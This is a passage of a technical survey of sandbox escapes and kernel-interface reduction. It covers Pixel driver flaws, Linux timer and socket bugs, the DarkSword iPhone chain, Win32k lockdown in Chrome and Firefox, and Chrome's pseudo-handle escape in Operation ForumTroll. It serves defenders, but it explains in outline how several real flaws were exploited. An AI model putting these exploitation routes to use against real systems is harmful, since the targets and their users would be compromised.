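The third, CVE-2025-36934, was the most useful for an escape. When a program opened the BigWave device, the driver created a record to hold the program's decoding job. A separate worker in the kernel ran the jobs. If the worker took too long, the program's request timed out, and the program could close the device. The driver then released the record even though the worker might still be using it. This is a use-after-free, like the one tiszka and colleagues found in Dawn. The usual fix is to keep the object until everything that uses it has finished.

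### What the Pixel 9 attack cost to build

In its review of the work, Google Project Zero estimated how long each stage took. Readers can use these estimates to compare the difficulty of finding a flaw with that of exploiting it.

| Stage | Dolby decoder | BigWave driver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 3 weeks to study the decoder and set up tools | About 4 weeks to write the driver-analysis tool |
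| Finding the flaw | Less than 2 days | Less than 1 day |
| Building a working exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks for a basic version |

Most of the preparation doesn't have to be repeated. DriverCartographer can be used on another phone, so the next driver flaw might take only the day of review and the time to exploit it. The figures leave out some unproductive work the team did reviewing other audio decoders, with mixed results. The researchers were also experts, and a less experienced group would have taken longer.

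Some of Android's protections slowed the team down, but two that should have made the attack harder weren't working on the Pixel 9. One, a system-call filter for the decoder's process, was missing, although it is part of standard Android and was present on several other Android 16 devices the team tested. The team estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month of work.

The other protection was kernel address randomization, which is supposed to load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to write. It was ineffective on Pixel phones because of a problem known since 2016, which Android and Linux developers had chosen not to prioritize. The team thinks that working randomization would have added about six weeks, and that they might have given up on this flaw as a result. Together, the two protections would have increased the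 time needed to build the exploit from about 11 weeks to at least 21.

A third protection, memory tagging, was present but switched off for most people. The hardware has supported it since the Pixel 8, but Pixel phones enable it only for users who turn on Advanced Protection mode. The processor labels blocks of memory and checks that each pointer carries a matching label, which catches many use-after-frees. Apple has introduced a similar feature on new iPhones, and Google's team expects that it would often, but not always, stop a kernel flaw like the one in BigWave.

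Apple's devices were also safe from the first step, as far as the team could establish. The source code of the Dolby decoder on Macs and iPhones had the same mistake, but the compiler had added a check that stopped the decoder from writing outside the block. Using the same compiler option could protect the decoder on other systems.

The team recommends that manufacturers verify that each protection works, ideally for every release, since a regression can otherwise go unnoticed. For the missing filter, the test could be as simple as attempting a forbidden system call from the decoder's process on a finished phone. Reading the source code of standard Android would have wrongly suggested that the filter was in place.

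### Pixel 10: a new driver with a simpler flaw

The Dolby half of the attack needed only modest changes for the Pixel 10, but the BigWave half no longer worked because the phone has no BigWave driver. Google Project Zero (2026) therefore looked for another driver reachable from the decoder's sandbox and found `/dev/vpu`, which operates a new video-decoding unit on the phone's chip. Comments in its source code indicated that BigWave's developers had also written this driver.

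Jenkins and a colleague, Jann Horn, found a serious flaw in the Pixel video driver after reviewing it for two hours. Linux has a standard framework for video devices, and a driver for an older chip from the same maker uses it. The Pixel driver bypassed that framework and gave programs direct access to the hardware's control registers, the small area of memory through which software operates a device.

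To do this, the driver made the registers appear in the program's own memory. The program specified how large an area it wanted, and the driver never compared that number with the actual size of the registers. Without that check, a program could ask for more and get access to whatever came next in the phone's physical memory. The kernel was in that range, so a sandboxed decoder could read and change it directly.

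Exploiting this bug didn't require winning a race or reusing freed memory. A full exploit took less than a day to write, compared with three weeks for a basic exploit on the Pixel 9. Google shipped a fix in February 2026.

Replacing the old driver removed its bugs, but the new one was easier to exploit. Jenkins had hoped that the BigWave reports would lead its developers to check their other drivers for obvious mistakes. Five months later, a quick reading of the new driver was enough to find one. Perhaps nobody acted on the earlier warning, or somebody reviewed the new driver and missed the problem. Either way, defenders have good reason to repeat the inventory of reachable drivers when new hardware arrives, even if the sandbox's rules haven't changed.

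### CVE-2025-38352: a race in Linux's timers

An attacker doesn't always need a device driver to reach the kernel. In the 2025 chain that used a flaw in the Mali graphics library, Charrier and colleagues saw attackers target the Linux kernel through its CPU timers from Chrome's GPU process, which runs inside the Android app sandbox.

CPU timers measure how much processor time a program has used and notify it when it reaches a limit. The flaw, CVE-2025-38352, could occur when a timer went off just as its thread was ending. streypaws, in *Race Against Time in the Kernel’s Clockwork*, traced the order of events:

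1. The kernel collects the timers that have run out and marks each as "firing", which means that it is still in use.
2. The kernel releases the lock that protects the ending thread's records, although it still has to process the timers.
3. At that moment, another process can clear away the last traces of the thread.
4. A request to delete one of the timers arrives. The code should check the "firing" mark first, but it looks for the thread before that, finds nothing, and skips the check.
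5. The kernel deletes the timer while the code from the first step is still using it.

The result is another use-after-free. The lock was meant to prevent this, but it belonged to a thread that could disappear. The fix, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-38352* (2025) reproduces from the Linux developers' notes, adds an initial check so that the kernel doesn't process the timers of a thread that is already ending. Kernels built with a setting that moves timer processing out of the interrupt handler were not vulnerable, because they always finish that processing before the thread reaches the dangerous stage.

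Linux's developers announced the fix in July 2025. SecurityWeek noted that a member of Google's Threat Analysis Group had reported the flaw, which suggested that spyware may have exploited it. Android's bulletin followed in September, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2025) relayed Google's warning that the flaw might be under limited, targeted exploitation.

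This case is harder to defend against than BigWave. A phone maker can block an audio decoder's access to a video driver, but timers are a basic kernel service with no device file to restrict. A defender could still ask whether a particular sandbox needs this type of timer.

### The socket feature that Chrome never used

Chrome's renderer on desktop Linux has a much tighter sandbox than an Android app, but Google Project Zero (2025) escaped it directly into the kernel on a PC running Debian. This was a research exercise that assumed an attacker already controlled the renderer. It demonstrated a route that does not appear in the record of attacks for 2025.

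The flaw, CVE-2025-38236, was in UNIX domain sockets, a common way for processes on the same computer to exchange data. Since 2021, Linux has let the sender mark a single byte as "out-of-band" so the recipient can read it ahead of everything else. Almost nothing uses this feature except some Oracle products, but Linux enabled it by default wherever these sockets were available. Until December 2024, developers could not build a kernel with the sockets but without the feature.

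Chrome never used the feature either. Its renderers needed sockets, so the sandbox allowed the system calls for sending and receiving, but the filter didn't check their flags, one of which turned the feature on.

The bug came from a mid-2024 fix for a minor fault in which reading from a socket could wrongly signal the end of the data. The fix introduced two memory errors. In both, the kernel could free an out-of-band message while keeping a pointer to it. Google's automated kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, found the first within about two months. The second went unnoticed until June 2025, when a researcher at Project Zero found it while reading the code.

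The two errors were very similar, but triggering the first took six system calls and triggering the second took eight. If a fuzzer chose calls at random and had a 1 in 50 chance of picking the right one at each step, two more steps would make success 2,500 times less likely. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new code, but the difficulty still grows quickly with each step. Project Zero suggests that fuzzers might get further by concentrating on one part of the kernel at a time. A clean result from a general kernel fuzzer gives defenders little assurance about features that depend on a long history of earlier calls.

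Three older cases followed the same pattern, in which Chrome allowed a common system call and unintentionally exposed a rare feature:

| System call | Ordinary purpose | Rare feature that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| `futex` | Making threads wait for one another | Priority inheritance, which had a bug reachable from the renderer |
| `memfd_create` | Creating a file that exists only in memory | Very large memory pages, used mostly by databases and similar servers |
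| `pipe2` | Passing data between processes | Notifications from the kernel's key-storage system |

Rarely used features tend to have more bugs than common ones, probably because fewer people use them and notice problems. Chrome has since stopped renderers from sending out-of-band messages, which closes this path even on computers whose kernels still have the bug.

The rest of the exploit used about a dozen kernel interfaces. Project Zero judged that some were obviously necessary for a renderer, while others seemed unnecessary. Several had no bug, but the researcher used them to arrange memory to suit the exploit or to slow the kernel down at the right moment, so removing an unneeded interface can help even if it is flawless. However, blocking a system call doesn't always remove what it provides. Chrome's filter forbids the call that returns the number of the processor core a program is running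 on, but the program can get that number without a system call.

### DarkSword: two kernel flaws in one iPhone chain

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) analyses an iPhone exploit chain that several groups had used since at least November 2025. They included a suspected Russian espionage group and customers of a Turkish surveillance vendor, and their targets were in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The chain worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7 and started when someone opened a malicious or compromised web page.

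| Step | Flaw | Faulty code | Zero-day? | Fixed in iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the renderer, before iOS 18.6 | CVE-2025-31277 | Safari's JavaScript engine | No | 18.6 |
| Take over the renderer, iOS 18.6 to 18.7 | CVE-2025-43529 | Safari's JavaScript engine | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| Get past pointer protection | CVE-2026-20700 | Apple's program loader | Yes | 26.3 |
| Renderer to GPU process | CVE-2025-14174 | ANGLE | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
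| GPU process to a media service | CVE-2025-43510 | Kernel memory management | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |
| Media service to kernel | CVE-2025-43520 | Kernel file-system code | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |

Charrier and colleagues did not describe a step after the ANGLE flaw, but DarkSword includes one. All three graphics escapes recorded for 2025 are therefore now known to have led to an attack on the kernel.

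Beer (2023) noted that Apple had recently removed the renderer's direct access to the graphics hardware on iOS. The attackers therefore had to go through the GPU process, which has more access but is also sandboxed. On Intel-based Macs, by contrast, RET2 found that the renderer's sandbox explicitly allowed direct access.

Their next step was unusual because it used a kernel flaw without taking over the kernel. To save memory, a kernel can use copy-on-write, which lets two processes share the same data until one of them changes it, and then gives that process its own copy. This keeps the processes apart only if the kernel makes the copy every time it should. An error in this mechanism let the attackers make `mediaplaybackd`, a system service for playing media, run functions of their choice. The service had broader permissions than the GPU process, and from there they could run the last exploit,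 which used a race in the kernel's file-system code to read and write kernel memory.

Attacking a single iPhone would have taken five of the six flaws, because the attackers needed only one of the two in the JavaScript engine. On the Pixel 9, the researchers needed two. The comparison illustrates the value of making attackers get through several sandboxes, though it isn't exact, since DarkSword came through the browser and the Pixel attack through an audio message. By the group's account, Apple broke the chain by fixing both kernel flaws in iOS 18.7.2, before it had fixed the ANGLE flaw or the newer JavaScript one.

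### Why the faulty code was within reach

The cases differ in who wrote the kernel code and in why a sandboxed process had access to it.

| Flaw | Who could reach it | Why they had access |
|---|---|---|
| Win32k menu code | Chrome's renderer on Windows 7 | Windows 7 had no setting to block Win32k for one process |
| BigWave driver | Media decoders on the Pixel 9 | Faster video decoding |
| VPU driver | Media decoders on the Pixel 10 | Faster video decoding |
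| Linux CPU timers | Chrome's GPU process on Android | Basic kernel service |
| Linux sockets | Chrome's renderer on Linux | A rare feature came with a common one |
| iOS memory management | Safari's GPU process | Basic kernel service |
| iOS file-system code | A media service | Basic kernel service |

Only the two Pixel drivers are hardware-specific code for a single product line, so these cases don't show that most kernel escapes go through such drivers. The Pixel flaws stand out because they took so little work to find, less than a day of review for one driver and two hours for the other. By contrast, the second socket bug survived for about a year while a fuzzer was testing the same code. Many more people read and test the core of Linux than a driver for one phone's video chip, and the bugs that remain in the core tend to be harder to find. But Project Zero's researchers chose the Pixel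 drivers because they expected to find flaws, so their success doesn't show what a typical driver is like.

Attackers also target device drivers. Google Threat Intelligence Group has detected 16 Android driver flaws used in real attacks since 2023, and Google says most driver-based kernel exploits on Android since 2021 have used the graphics driver.

Fixes to vendor code also don't always reach every version of a driver. The JPEG driver that Jenkins examined on the MediaTek phones lacked a bounds check (CVE-2023-32837), which let a program read and write outside an array. MediaTek's code scanner had flagged the mistake, and the company fixed it in July 2021, apparently without recognizing it as a security problem. But MediaTek maintained several versions of the driver and fixed only some of them. Jenkins found that the Asus phone had the fix, while the Xiaomi, which was fully updated and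 still supported, did not. When one version of a driver is fixed, the others need to be checked for the same mistake.

Maar, a researcher at Graz University of Technology who worked on the study of 131 Android devices, reports that devices with one known driver flaw often have many, and that flaws often disappear because a new model replaces the old one, which never receives an update. Test code written for a chipmaker's driver also works on phones from different brands. An attacker can therefore reuse one driver flaw widely, and a buyer can't judge a phone's exposure from its brand alone.

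Project Zero recommends rewriting the most vulnerable drivers in safer languages such as Rust, reviewing new ones consistently, making them easier to update, and letting fewer unprivileged processes reach them. Reducing access is probably the best place to start, because it also protects against flaws nobody has found. Some access can be removed without losing speed. For example, if Android put audio decoders in a category of their own, video would still play through the fast hardware, but a malicious audio message could no longer reach the video driver.

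## Removing kernel interfaces: Win32k lockdown and its counterparts

Since Windows 8 came out in 2012, Windows has had a setting that blocks a sandboxed process from using Win32k, the kernel's drawing code. Before browser developers could turn it on, they had to find everything their browsers used Win32k for and provide another way to do it. Chrome's developers worked for about two years before they could enable the setting for renderers, and Firefox's developers spent about four years on the necessary redesign.

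### How drawing code ended up in the kernel

In the first versions of Windows NT, almost all the code for managing windows and drawing ran in ordinary processes. This was slow on the computers of the time, so Microsoft moved much of it into the kernel in Windows NT 4, released in 1996. Forshaw, a Google Project Zero researcher who extended Win32k lockdown to Chrome's plug-ins, calls the result a "large fragile mess" and notes that the move came years before Microsoft made security a priority.

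The move gave every Windows process access to more than a thousand Win32k system calls, and a sandbox couldn't block them. The token limits what a process can open, but a process can make a system call without opening anything first. So even a renderer with almost no rights could make the kernel run Win32k code on data the renderer chose.

One research project that Forshaw mentions found 31 bugs in that code, and other researchers have found hundreds more. Forshaw says the ordinary Windows system calls, which handle things like files and memory, also have exploitable flaws occasionally, but far fewer.

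### What the Windows 8 setting does

Win32k lockdown prevents threads, the sequences of instructions that run within a process, from gaining access to Win32k. According to Microsoft's *Exploit protection reference*, a new thread starts without this access. The kernel normally converts it into a "GUI thread", which can use the whole interface, when it first makes a Win32k call. With lockdown on, the kernel does not convert it.

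Forshaw (2016), in *The Joy of Sandbox Mitigations*, found by studying the kernel's code that a thread already converted to a GUI thread keeps its access to Win32k even if the process turns on lockdown later. Several standard Windows libraries make Win32k calls while they load, so a program's first thread may be a GUI thread before any of the program's own code runs. The browser process therefore has to set lockdown when it creates the renderer.

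The libraries then fail to start properly because the kernel refuses their calls. Some refused calls also return misleading values. Forshaw tested one function that should return either a valid handle (a reference to an object) or zero. Under lockdown it returned an error number instead, which a program that checked only for zero would have treated as a handle.

Lockdown can't be turned off once it is set, and child processes inherit it, so an attacker who takes over a renderer can't simply undo it.

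### Chrome's renderers: start-up and fonts

In June 2014, Chromium's developers added code to make renderers work under lockdown. According to Chromium's *Sandbox policy and intercepts for the MITIGATION_WIN32K_DISABLE policy for renderer processes*, three Windows functions that ran during renderer startup depended on Win32k. The developers intercepted these functions and made them report success without doing anything. Basic renderers then worked on Windows 8, but Flash did not.

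Moving text drawing off Win32k took more work. Chrome handled fonts with GDI, an old Windows drawing interface that depends on Win32k. The developers replaced it with DirectWrite, a newer Microsoft library that draws text inside the process. Chromium's *Support DirectWrite with sandbox on* describes the two changes that made this work in a sandbox. The renderer warmed up DirectWrite by loading the library, creating a font and measuring some characters, and a new sandbox rule let the renderer read the fonts folder.

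The replacement also reduced the damage a font bug could do. A flaw in kernel font code could let an attacker take over the whole computer, while the same flaw in a library inside the renderer would compromise only the renderer, which a hostile page may already control.

### Plug-ins and the video that stopped playing

Chrome ran plug-ins such as Flash and PDFium, its PDF viewer, in separate processes without lockdown. In July 2015, intruders published the internal files of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware. The files included a working Chrome exploit that took over Flash and then escaped the sandbox through Win32k. Lockdown on renderers could not have stopped it, so Forshaw set out to extend the protection to plug-ins.

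He began by listing the functions that each plug-in imported from the Windows libraries that call Win32k. He then opened many different files in Flash and PDFium under a debugger set to pause at every Win32k call he had identified. Nearly all the calls were for listing fonts. For PDFium, he reused font code from its Linux and Mac versions. *Added a fallback Win32 font information class for win32k lockdown* (Sepez, 2015) describes how PDFium switches to that code when it detects that Win32k is unavailable. Google did not have Flash's source code, so Adobe had to make the change there.

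Everything then seemed to work until Forshaw tried copy-protected video. Some videos require HDCP, which encrypts the signal between the computer and the display, and turning it on takes a few Win32k calls. Both of his searches had missed these calls, because he hadn't played any protected video while the debugger was running and because Flash looked up the functions only when it needed them instead of importing them in the normal way.

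The teams responsible for copy protection could not easily change their code, so Forshaw made the sandbox forward these calls to another Chrome process that did not have lockdown. This didn't weaken the copy protection, because the plug-in and the graphics driver encrypt the data they exchange and don't rely on the process in between to protect it. However, it left a path from a sandboxed plug-in to the graphics driver. Forshaw checked the forwarded data as well as he could but was still uneasy about passing opaque data to a driver.

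Testing took longer than writing the code. Chrome's developers can turn on a feature for a random group of users who have agreed to share statistics, then compare that group's crashes, hangs and start-up times with those of a control group. On Windows 10, Chrome was as stable as before or slightly more so. On Windows 8.1 and earlier it was less stable, and Forshaw could not find the cause. He suspected antivirus programs and other software that insert their own code into Chrome's processes, since that code could crash if it relied on Win32k.

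In October 2016, Chrome 54 therefore turned on lockdown for plug-ins, but only on Windows 10. The work had taken almost ten months, from Forshaw's first patch in September 2015 to his last in June 2016.

Code that other products insert into renderers remains a problem for sandboxes. In the 2025 source code of Chrome 139, *sandbox_win.cc* lists 12 libraries that Chromium's developers know or strongly suspect cause renderer crashes. The libraries come from products such as Comodo Internet Security and RealPlayer, and the sandbox removes them before they can run any code.

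### Firefox's rollout

Mozilla introduced lockdown for content processes in Firefox 100, in May 2022. Firefox had used Win32k for more than fonts, so Mozilla first had to move or replace several features.

| Feature | What Mozilla did | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing web pages | Moved all of it to the GPU process by Firefox 92 | None described |
| 2D drawing by a page's script | Recorded the commands and replayed them in the GPU process | Some sites became slower and others faster |
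| WebGL | Moved access to the GPU out of the content process and added checks between processes | None described |
| Buttons and other form controls | Made Firefox draw its own | Unstyled controls no longer looked like those of Windows |
| Line breaks in Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer | Forwarded the requests to another process and stored the answers | Speed was satisfactory and sometimes better |

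The slowdown mostly affected sites that repeatedly read back the pixels they had drawn, because those pixels now had to come from another process. Mozilla reduced the delay by detecting one common pattern and preparing the data in advance.

WebGL needed new checks because Firefox had been validating all its commands in the content process, where an attacker could skip them.

Firefox used Windows functions to find line breaks in a few languages where its own code could not do so reliably, and those functions depend on Win32k. The developers discovered this dependency only when they ran Firefox's full test suite with Win32k calls blocked and the browser crashed.

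Code that other companies insert into Firefox also caused trouble. Firefox avoids loading `user32`, a Windows library that uses Win32k, but the inserted code sometimes loads it anyway. COM, the Windows system that lets programs use one another's components, then makes Win32k calls as it starts up. Those calls fail under lockdown, and features that rely on COM, including Firefox's support for accessibility tools, stop working without warning. Firefox works around this by intercepting COM's check for `user32` and reporting that the library isn't there, according to Searchfox, an index of Firefox's source code.

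While working on Firefox 98, Mozilla's developers twice turned on lockdown by default in Nightly, Firefox's earliest test version, and twice reversed the change. Mozilla's *[meta] Remove win32k access from content process* records that the first attempt caused test failures and the second broke tabs on at least Windows 8.1. Mozilla's *Limit win32k lockdown for content to win10 1709 (build 16299) or later* then made Windows 10 version 1709, released in October 2017, the minimum for lockdown because Mozilla had a workaround only for that version and later ones. Mozilla later decided not to support lockdown on older versions because other security work was more valuable.

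Lockdown also had an unexpected benefit. Without the Win32k libraries to load, Firefox opened new tabs about 15% faster.

### Did lockdown stop real attacks?

Three known attacks on Chrome users used a Win32k flaw to escape the sandbox, or tried to:

| Attack | Would lockdown have stopped the escape? |
|---|---|
| Hacking Team's exploit, 2015 | Not at the time, because it started in Flash. The 2016 extension to plug-ins would have. |
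| Win32k zero-day, October 2016 | Yes, in Chrome on Windows 10. |
| CVE-2019-0808, 2019 | Yes, but the known attacks were on Windows 7, which has no such setting. |

The 2016 case is the strongest evidence. Mehta and Leonard reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 October and made it public ten days later in *Disclosing vulnerabilities to protect users* (2016), when attackers were using the flaw and Microsoft had not yet released a fix. They confirmed that lockdown prevented this escape from Chrome's sandbox on Windows 10.

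The 2019 attack is weaker evidence, because Lecigne credited newer Windows protections in general, of which lockdown was only one. It also shows that attackers could still use a Win32k flaw against people with older computers. Some of lockdown's benefit may therefore have come from pushing attackers toward other victims.

It is less clear where attackers on up-to-date Windows went instead. Charrier and colleagues describe five browser escapes from 2025. Only one was specific to Windows, and it went through Chrome's message code. The Microsoft Edge escape at Pwn2Own in 2026 used logic bugs in unnamed components. Both cases fit a move away from Win32k, but two cases are too few to establish one. Microsoft has also worked on Win32k's code, which may have made flaws there harder to find.

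### Processes that have to draw

Microsoft intends Win32k lockdown for processes that have no user interface. Chrome's browser process displays the browser's windows, so it can't use lockdown. In Chromium's example from February 2020, the GPU process had the same list of Windows protections as a renderer except for Win32k lockdown, which the audio and data-decoding processes also lacked.

In 2025, Chromium's source code still turned on Win32k lockdown for only two types of utility process, both general-purpose. Utility processes do various jobs for the browser. Graphics also limits other restrictions. For example, the process that runs AI models on the user's device needs a looser token because a stricter one breaks Direct3D, the Windows graphics interface.

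An attacker can therefore still reach Win32k from a web page by first taking over a process that has access to it. The GPU process is an obvious choice because any page can send it commands. Lockdown adds this step to the exploit chain, and its value depends on how hard the GPU process is to break into.

In the 2016 Anniversary Update to Windows 10, Microsoft added a filter for processes that need some of Win32k. It blocked some Win32k calls and left the rest available. Only Microsoft's own programs could use it, including the original version of Edge. Improsec's *Win32k System Call Filtering Deep Dive* found that the filter left open the calls an attacker would need to exploit a flaw after triggering it, so the protection depended on whether the filter blocked the call that contained the flaw. Microsoft said the filter would stop every observed attack using the October 2016 zero-day, but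 Forshaw pointed out that this did not mean it blocked the flaw completely. A filter like this still gives some protection to a process that can't do without Win32k.

Moving code out of the kernel doesn't remove its bugs. In Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft moved font parsing from the kernel to a restricted process. A developer warned in a note at Mozilla that this process has slightly more privilege than a Chrome renderer, so a font flaw could still give an attacker a little extra access. The process could once create any file on the disk, which would have been far more useful to an attacker. In Firefox 117, Mozilla turned on a setting that blocks non-system fonts in several helper processes.

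Lockdown also does not block the ordinary Windows system calls. Microsoft has since added a narrower restriction on one of them, the call programs use to send commands to file systems. *PROCESS_MITIGATION_SYSTEM_CALL_DISABLE_POLICY structure (winnt.h)* lists the 12 commands that still work under this restriction. Eleven of them are for pipes, which carry data between processes. Chrome 139 includes this restriction in its standard settings for sandboxed processes.

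A larger change may be coming. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* for the second quarter of 2026 announced that Chromium had started work with Microsoft on a "basic sandbox", which should make the renderer's sandbox much stronger. The announcement gave no technical details and said the project would take several quarters.

### Counterparts on Linux, Android and Mac

On Linux, developers can be more selective and can remove one system call at a time, or allow a call only with certain flags. They do this with seccomp, a feature that lets a program give the kernel a filter to run before each system call. The filter receives the call's number and argument values, and can allow the call, return an error or end the process.

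Some system call arguments are addresses in the program's memory, and the filter can't read what is stored there. When a program opens a file, for example, the filter receives the address of the file's name but not the name itself, so it can't allow one file and refuse another. Sandboxes have to make that decision elsewhere, for instance by blocking the call and having a privileged process open approved files.

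Android also uses SELinux rules to control access to drivers. Each device file has a label, and the rules determine which categories of process may open files with that label. A rule can also restrict which command numbers a category may send to a driver. Listing the permitted commands is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a command that a manufacturer adds later stays blocked until somebody allows it.

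A list of permitted commands does not protect against flaws in those commands. It also covers only numbered commands, and drivers accept other kinds of requests. The flaw in the Pixel 10's video driver was in the code that shares the device's memory with a program, so such a list would not have blocked it, but denying the decoder access to the device file would have.

Drawing also makes it harder to remove kernel interfaces on Android and desktop Linux. As of Chrome 128, in 2024, Chromium listed the GPU process as unsandboxed on both.

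On other systems, programs often reach the screen mainly through a privileged program, and Mozilla blocked that route too. Firefox 95 stopped content processes on Macs from contacting WindowServer, the program that manages what appears on the screen, and its processes started about 30% to 70% faster as a result. Firefox 99 did the same on Linux for the X11 server, which only weakly protects the programs that use it from one another. Both changes relied on some of the same work as the Windows lockdown.

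### How to remove an interface from a process

The same steps apply to a group of system calls, a device file or a driver command:

1. **Log what the process uses.** Search the code for calls to the interface, then run the program and record the calls it actually makes. Windows has an audit mode that records which Win32k calls lockdown would have blocked, and SELinux can log violations for a single category without enforcing the rules. Include features that few people use, such as protected video, printing, accessibility tools and less common languages.
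2. **Replace what you can and forward the rest.** It is best to do the work inside the sandboxed process, as DirectWrite does with fonts. If that is impossible, send the request to a process that still has access, and check every value there. Chromium's design document makes clear that forwarding calls is only for compatibility and provides no security. Each forwarded call gives an attacker another message to try.
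3. **Turn on the block and run every test.** This can reveal uses that the log missed, as it did with Firefox's line breaks.
4. **Apply the block before the process handles any outside data.** For Win32k, that means when the process is created. Then attempt a forbidden call from inside the finished product to confirm that it fails. On Windows, Chrome's chrome://sandbox page also shows which processes have the block.
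5. **Release it gradually and watch for breakage.** Compare crashes, hangs and start-up times with those of a control group, and look at each version of the operating system separately. Keep a way to turn the block off remotely at first, then remove it. Chrome's developers kept one for plug-in lockdown in Chrome 54 and planned to drop it in Chrome 56.

Administrators can also use the exploit protection settings in Windows to turn on Win32k lockdown for programs they did not write. A program that shows its windows from a single process will break, so it's worth using audit mode first. Windows applies the setting by file name or path, regardless of version, so a program could stop working after an update that makes it use Win32k, without any change to the settings.

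## Escapes through messages to more privileged processes

When developers take an ability away from a sandboxed process, another process usually has to provide it on request. In Firefox, for example, a sandboxed process asks another process where to break lines of Thai text. A flaw in the code that answers such requests can let an attacker escape the sandbox.

### Four things to check in a message

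A privileged process should establish four things before it acts on a message:

1. who sent it
2. whether that sender may ask for this
3. whether the values in it are valid
4. whether the objects it refers to still exist

The receiver should work out the sender's identity from its own records. In Chrome, the browser process already knows which website it loaded in each renderer, so a renderer does not need to name its site, and a compromised one could name a different site. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* treats any message that makes the renderer supply this information as a design error and quite possibly a vulnerability.

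Chrome can also give a renderer a connection that works only for its own site. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes how this protects cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. The browser process gives each renderer a cookie manager restricted to that renderer's site, so a forged message on that connection can't fetch another site's cookies.

Some facts are harder to verify because only the renderer sees them, such as whether the user really clicked on the page. The threat model lists protection against faked clicks as unfinished. It also lists a gap on Android, where one renderer may host several sites. In some cases the browser process can't stop such a renderer from requesting data belonging to a site that has its own renderer. *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?* (Drescher, Klein and Johns, 2026) presents a way to detect this kind of error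 automatically.

A privileged process that knows who sent a message still has to check what the sender is allowed to do. If it uses its own rights to do something the sender has no right to do, security researchers call it a confused deputy. GCVE's *CVE-2025-26452* describes an example on Android, in which an attacker could get other apps' task snapshots, which are pictures of recently used apps.

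Chromium's guide uses downloads to show how to avoid this. Suppose a renderer asks the browser process to save a file under a given name. If the name includes a folder, the browser process should kill the renderer, because an uncompromised renderer would never send one. Otherwise, it should remove anything risky from the name, such as leading dots, and save the file in a folder it has chosen itself, so that the renderer can influence only the file's name.

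Invalid values often cause arithmetic errors. A renderer might send the width and height of an image, and the browser process might multiply them to decide how much memory to set aside. If the result overflows, the browser process sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it, as the Dolby decoder on the Pixel 9 did. Chromium tells developers to check for overflow and reject the message, which normally kills the renderer. Trying to repair bad values would add code that an attacker could exploit.

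Firefox has a mechanism to stop developers from forgetting to validate message data. Mozilla's *Security/Tainting IPC Data* explains that developers can mark the contents of a message as tainted. Other code then has to validate a value before comparing it with anything or using it in a calculation.

A message may also refer to an object that the privileged process has already deleted. In 2019, Mark Brand of Google Project Zero chose a bug of this type from a collection of possible Chrome escapes because the attacker could decide both when Chrome released the object and when Chrome used it again (Brand 2019, *Virtually Unlimited Memory*). Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* (2020) describes another such bug, a use-after-free in the browser process that also affected Edge. Chromium requires the privileged process to control how long an object exists, whatever the renderer does.

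That rule is harder to follow when two languages share an object. GitHub's *The fugitive in Java* analyses CVE-2021-30528, a use-after-free that arose between the C++ and Java parts of Chrome on Android. An attacker who exploited it from a renderer gained the rights of an ordinary Android app.

Public descriptions often don't reveal which check was missing. Chrome 151 fixed a flaw on Macs that Averlon's *CVE-2026-17711* calls a "race in Downloads". The name suggests that something changed between a check and the action that depended on it. The release also fixed a possible escape that Averlon's *CVE-2026-17856* calls an "inappropriate implementation in Network", a label too broad to identify the mistake. To classify a flaw, you generally need the fix or a detailed analysis.

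### Operation ForumTroll and CVE-2025-2783

In mid-March 2025, the security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections in Russia. Attackers had emailed invitations to the Primakov Readings, a scientific and expert forum, to people at media outlets, universities, research centres, government bodies and financial institutions. Each email had a personal link that worked only briefly. Opening the link in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser was enough to infect the computer.

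Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* reports that the company's exploit-detection software caught the code that escaped Chrome's sandbox. The company never obtained the exploit that took over the renderer. By the time its analysts examined the site, the link only redirected visitors to the forum's real website, and waiting for another wave of attacks to capture the exploit would have put more people at risk. Fixing the sandbox escape was still enough to break the exploit chain.

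The escape depended on handles, the numbers Windows programs use to refer to files, threads and other objects. A handle has meaning only inside the process that holds it, so sharing an object requires creating a new handle for the recipient. Renderers lack the rights to do that for one another, so Chrome's messaging code lets them send a handle through the browser process, which copies it with the Windows function `DuplicateHandle`.

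Windows treats a few numbers as pseudo handles. For example, −1 means "the current process" and −2 means "the current thread", so what they refer to depends on which process or thread uses them. Pseudo handles made programs simpler and a little faster, which mattered more on old computers.

Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* reports that the compromised renderer sent −2 as the handle to pass on. When the browser process tried to copy it, Windows interpreted −2 as the browser process's own thread and created a real handle to that thread. The browser process then sent this handle to the renderer. The attackers could use it to pause the thread and change what it did next, which let them run code with the user's full access rights.

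The message was well formed, the renderer was allowed to send handles, and the thread existed. The problem was that the handle's value had a different meaning for the receiver than for the sender. Kaspersky's analysts were puzzled at first because the exploit did nothing obviously forbidden.

### A check that Chrome already had

Chrome's messaging code already rejected the pseudo handle −1, but its newer part, a library called ipcz, did not reject −2. Chromium's developers had dealt with the wider problem before, in an older part of Mojo that tested for every pseudo handle from −1 to −12. Alex Gough, a Chrome security engineer, fixed ipcz in *Avoid receiving or sending sentinel handle values* (2025) by moving that test into a shared library and applying it to handles going in both directions.

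The test's lower limit is −12 because, according to a comment in the code, that was the furthest value known to have caused problems in fuzzing, and there seems to be no official documentation of which pseudo handles exist. If Windows gives a special meaning to a number below −12, the test won't catch it.

Google released the fix on 25 March 2025. The following month, Chromium's developers wrote rules for handling these values throughout the project. Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* describes a related risk with Windows functions that return −1 to report an error, because −1 also means "the current process". If the browser process failed to open a file and sent the result to a renderer without checking it, it could give the renderer a handle to the browser process itself. The guidelines tell developers to use zero for a missing handle and to keep real handles in a wrapper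 that refuses pseudo handles.

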